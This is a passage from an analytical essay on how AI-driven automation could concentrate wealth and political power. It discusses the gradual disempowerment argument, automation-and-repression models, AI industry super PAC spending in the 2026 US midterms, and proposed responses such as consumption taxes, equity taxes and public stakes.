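The formula also assumes that x and y stay the same however large the shock is. A government might cope with a small rise in unemployment but not with a large one, in which case xy could be 0.2 for small shocks and above 1 for big ones. It would eventually have to fall below 1 again, because there is a limit to how unequal wealth can be. Bell and Korinek's new state of society would need xy to change in roughly this way. They add that the loop can also amplify improvements. If xy is 0.2, a policy that at first reduces inequality by 1 reduces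 it by 1.25 in the end.

### If governments and firms need people less

A more radical argument is that AI could remove one of the main reasons why governments and firms serve most people at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, both make versions of it. It rests on four premises:

1. Governments and firms serve most people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
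2. AI could do so much of the work that this need largely disappears.
3. Elections, laws and consumer choice would not be enough to protect people without it.
4. Whoever gains power in one area, such as the economy, can use it to gain power in others, such as politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people constrains even dictatorships. A totalitarian state has to staff its police with people, who can refuse orders. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for economic reasons and became democracies about two generations later. If AI did the policing and the work, rulers would have less to lose by ignoring the public. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or government gains something by handing AI a little more of its work.

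Carvalho writes that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped their factories. He argues that AI would let employers replace strikers and help governments suppress dissent. He cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology was effective at suppressing unrest. In his view, cheap AI that anyone can run would not protect people, since it would replace workers just as well as expensive AI.

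Carvalho also expects taxes to become harder to collect. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on the factory's profits, and the people it employs to cook and clean pay tax on their wages. If the family switches the factory to making robots that grow its food and look after its house, it sells nothing and pays no wages, so there is little left to tax. He describes all this as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences.

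If the argument is right, data from the past would underestimate y, because past governments still needed the people whose trust they had lost.

### Oil states, pensioners and the history of the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. Kuwait has no personal income tax, and in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament. But the state gives citizens free health care and secure government jobs, so rulers who don't need people's taxes may still look after them. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreign workers, who get much less even though the economy depends on their labour.

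Norway is harder to reconcile with the argument. It found oil in 1969, more than fifty years after men and women had won equal voting rights, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are already strong. However, oil replaced only some of the state's income, and Norway still taxes wages and needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. AI could replace both the tax income and the workers.

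Pensioners do no paid work and rarely fight in wars, yet politicians compete for their votes. For more than a decade, British governments have, with one exception, raised the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour isn't needed. But pensioners also have the support of workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If almost everyone depended on the state, there would be no large group of indispensable workers to support them.

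The history of the vote gives mixed support. MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, an article on Acemoglu's work, points out that democratic participation grew along with the industrial economy in Britain, the United States and other countries. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, during a war that had required millions of soldiers and factory workers. But New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without such a war. Carvalho mentions another explanation, that rival politicians within the elite extend the vote to win supporters. AI would not obviously weaken that motive.

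The plantation economy of the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, who had no rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold their work. Premise 1 is therefore plausible in a weak form, in which being needed helps people win rights but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The argument depends most on premise 3, which can't be tested against history because no country has yet had a population that could vote but whose work hardly anyone needed.

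### Redistribution or repression

Owners who fear unrest could share their gains or use force. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) compares these options in a mathematical model. In the model, workers revolt if they expect enough others to join in, and a successful revolt permanently takes away the owners' capital. Automation makes revolt more likely by widening the gap between capital and labour. Individual firms ignore this risk, so they automate more than owners as a group would like. A state that represents the owners can limit automation, pay for public services that workers would lose if they revolted, or repress the workers.

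Repression has a large fixed cost, such as the cost of an army, while the cost of redistribution grows with automation. Suppose that repression always costs 8% of output, and that keeping workers content costs 3% when capital receives 40% of income, 7% when it receives 60% and 12% when it receives 80%. A state that chooses the less expensive option redistributes at first, then switches to repression when capital's share is between 60% and 80%.

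Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the economy tends towards repression in the long run unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, owners become more willing to support a coup as capital accumulates. AI surveillance could make this happen sooner by making repression cheaper.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the state acts for the owners, which a working democracy is supposed to prevent. Real governments have also responded in different ways. Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, American authorities arranged compensation for coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil used both repression and compensation in response to land protests in the 1990s.

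### AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

Bell and Korinek's loop needs wealth to buy influence. The AI industry tried to buy some in the 2026 elections for the US Congress, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those linked to the industry spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (The $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-generated ads is a separate figure, since anyone can pay for such an ad.)

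The money came from two networks with different aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, whose chief executive gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

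The networks spent more than $21 million, over a quarter of the total, on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount spent on any of these races was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

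Win rates are a poor guide to the power of such money. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already clear or likely favourites, and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The crypto and AI industries together spent about $250 million, more than two thirds of it from crypto. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine defeats in the twelve competitive races called by the day after the vote.

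The money may have had an effect despite these defeats, since Graham might have lost by more without it. Donors may also care more about how the winners behave afterwards than about who wins, and a politician who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may be less willing to write an AI law. White says that much of crypto's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that these defeats have weakened it.

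The sums are also tiny for the companies. The $79 million is about 0.02% of what the five largest American technology firms spent on equipment and buildings in 2025. If a new law would cost the industry $10 billion, spending $79 million pays off even if it lowers the chance of that law by only 0.8 percentage points.

Public anger seems to have limited the industry's influence this time. The networks cut back their spending on congressional races as opposition to data centres and fears about jobs grew, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. One election is not enough to estimate y, but a reaction like this would make it smaller, or even negative.

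### Whether money changes policy

Carvalho cites three works as evidence that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than everyone else. But one of them, a 2003 article by Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues, is partly evidence against this. It reviewed dozens of studies and found that campaign contributions usually had no detectable effect on how legislators voted.

Martin Gilens's book *Affluence and Influence* (2012) supports Carvalho better. Gilens compared surveys on well over a thousand proposed policies with what the government later did. When rich and poor Americans disagreed, policy followed the preferences of the rich and was almost unrelated to those of the poor. But when Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the data in 2017, they found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine proposals in ten. When those two groups disagreed, the rich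 got their way only slightly more than half the time.

Both findings can be true, because the middle class often wants what the rich want and gets it for that reason. If AI moved income from wages to profits, their interests could diverge more sharply, for example on capital taxes. An industry may also influence a minister without votes or donations, for instance if the minister hopes to work in it later. None of these studies examined AI companies.

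### Taxes for an economy with less paid work

Governments can break the loop by sharing AI's gains before they turn into political power. Taxation is the obvious tool, but most tax systems rely heavily on wages. A 30% tax on all wages raises 18% of national income if the labour share is 60%, but only 6% if the share drops to 20%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%.

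One recommendation is to move to taxes on consumption. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because under either one $100 buys $80 worth of goods. It therefore reaches owners who live on old fortunes, and it doesn't discourage new investment.

Consumption taxes tend to be regressive because poorer people spend a larger share of their income, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out. Equal payments to everyone can correct this. Suppose one household buys goods worth $30,000 before tax and another buys $200,000 worth. At a 25% tax rate, they pay $7,500 and $50,000. If the government splits the revenue equally between them, each gets $28,750, and the poorer household gains $21,250 overall.

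The consumption tax would give poorer people more to live on, but it would do less to reduce the wealth that buys influence, which is part of the loop. An owner who reinvests nearly all her profits would pay little of the tax for years, and a donation to a super PAC would not be taxed as a purchase.

Taxes on capital address that wealth directly, but some discourage investment. If investors need a return of 5% to build a data centre and it earns 12%, economists call the extra 7 points rent. A government can tax the rent heavily and the data centre will still be built, but taxing the first 5 points may stop the project. In practice, rent is hard to separate from the return investors need, since a high return may be the reward for a risk that could have gone badly.

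Korinek and Lockwood imagine a more distant future in which AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves. A tax on human consumption would miss the share that AI systems use, so they propose taxing AI capital. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to *Public finance in the age of AI*, the Brookings version of the paper. Anthropic had no input into the paper.

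Economists also disagree about whether to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that governments should subsidise AI and tax other capital. In its model, AI narrows the pay gap between office and manual workers, which gives well-paid people less reason to work less so that they are taxed as low earners. The model may be right about wages, but wealth can become more concentrated even as the wage gap narrows.

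A tax on AI companies' profits might at first raise too little to compensate the workers AI replaces. In Jackson and Kanik's model of a monopoly AI supplier, the supplier's early profits grow more slowly than those workers' losses. Until profits were large enough to cover the losses, the government would also have to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising.

### Public stakes, competition and support for workers

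A government can also own part of the AI industry. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 review, mentions a proposal for equity taxes, which companies pay in shares instead of cash. A company with 90 million shares could issue 10 million new ones to a public fund, giving the fund a tenth of the company. Equity taxes suit AI because investors value the companies highly while many still make losses, and a profit tax would collect nothing from the loss-making ones yet. Korinek and Lockwood recommend buying public stakes early as a kind of insurance, because it is uncertain how profitable AI will be.

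Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution through the state can backfire. If people live mainly on government payments, they lose their economic power over the state, and the state gains some over them. Giving each citizen shares, known as universal basic capital, would reduce this danger, though poorer people might soon have to sell them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* goes further and proposes treating AI as a commons, along with a wealth tax and a basic income.

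Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool because it limits the power of individual AI companies, but its effect on workers is less clear. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competition enlarges the economy but makes the workers AI can replace worse off, so there would be more to redistribute and a greater need to do so.

Other policies aim to keep people's work valuable. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that firms and developers underinvest in AI that helps people learn skills and take on new tasks. They propose nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise. Timcke wants hiring and training a worker to be taxed the same as buying software. Bell and Korinek also propose stronger unions and a say for workers in how their employers use technology.

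Rules that require firms to keep people in jobs have an advantage over cash payments if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people keep their bargaining power when their work is needed. But these rules become more expensive as AI improves. A firm that has to keep people in jobs that AI does better will look for ways around the rule, and a country that enforces it may fall behind others that don't.

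Bell and Korinek also propose public funding of election campaigns and limits on officials moving between government and industry, which would weaken the loop. How much this would help depends on the loop's strength. With xy at 0.2, breaking the loop completely would cut the final rise in inequality from 1.25 to 1, while halving the original shock would cut it to about 0.63. Breaking the loop would reduce inequality more than halving the shock only if xy were above 0.5.

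### Would governments adopt any of this?

Governments have made large changes to taxes and welfare before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, the modern income tax, estate and wealth taxes, and value added tax as changes that each followed a major shift in the economy, though sometimes late.

Public stakes have precedents too. Alaska began putting part of its oil income into a fund in the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999, 83% of its voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. Even so, the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016 when oil income fell. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already awarded, but it did not give the shares to citizens.

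Some AI companies say they would accept higher taxes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that a solution would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI has suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and AI profits. Such statements are easy to make before a parliament proposes a specific rate. OpenAI's president was also helping to fund a campaign for light regulation at the time.

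Voters may do more to bring about change. The votes against data centres show that they will oppose the industry when they have a direct choice, although stopping a building near one's home is easier to support than a new tax system. Weinzierl's precedents also come from a time when governments and employers needed workers. If AI reduces that need, workers would have to rely on voting to win reforms they could once win by striking.
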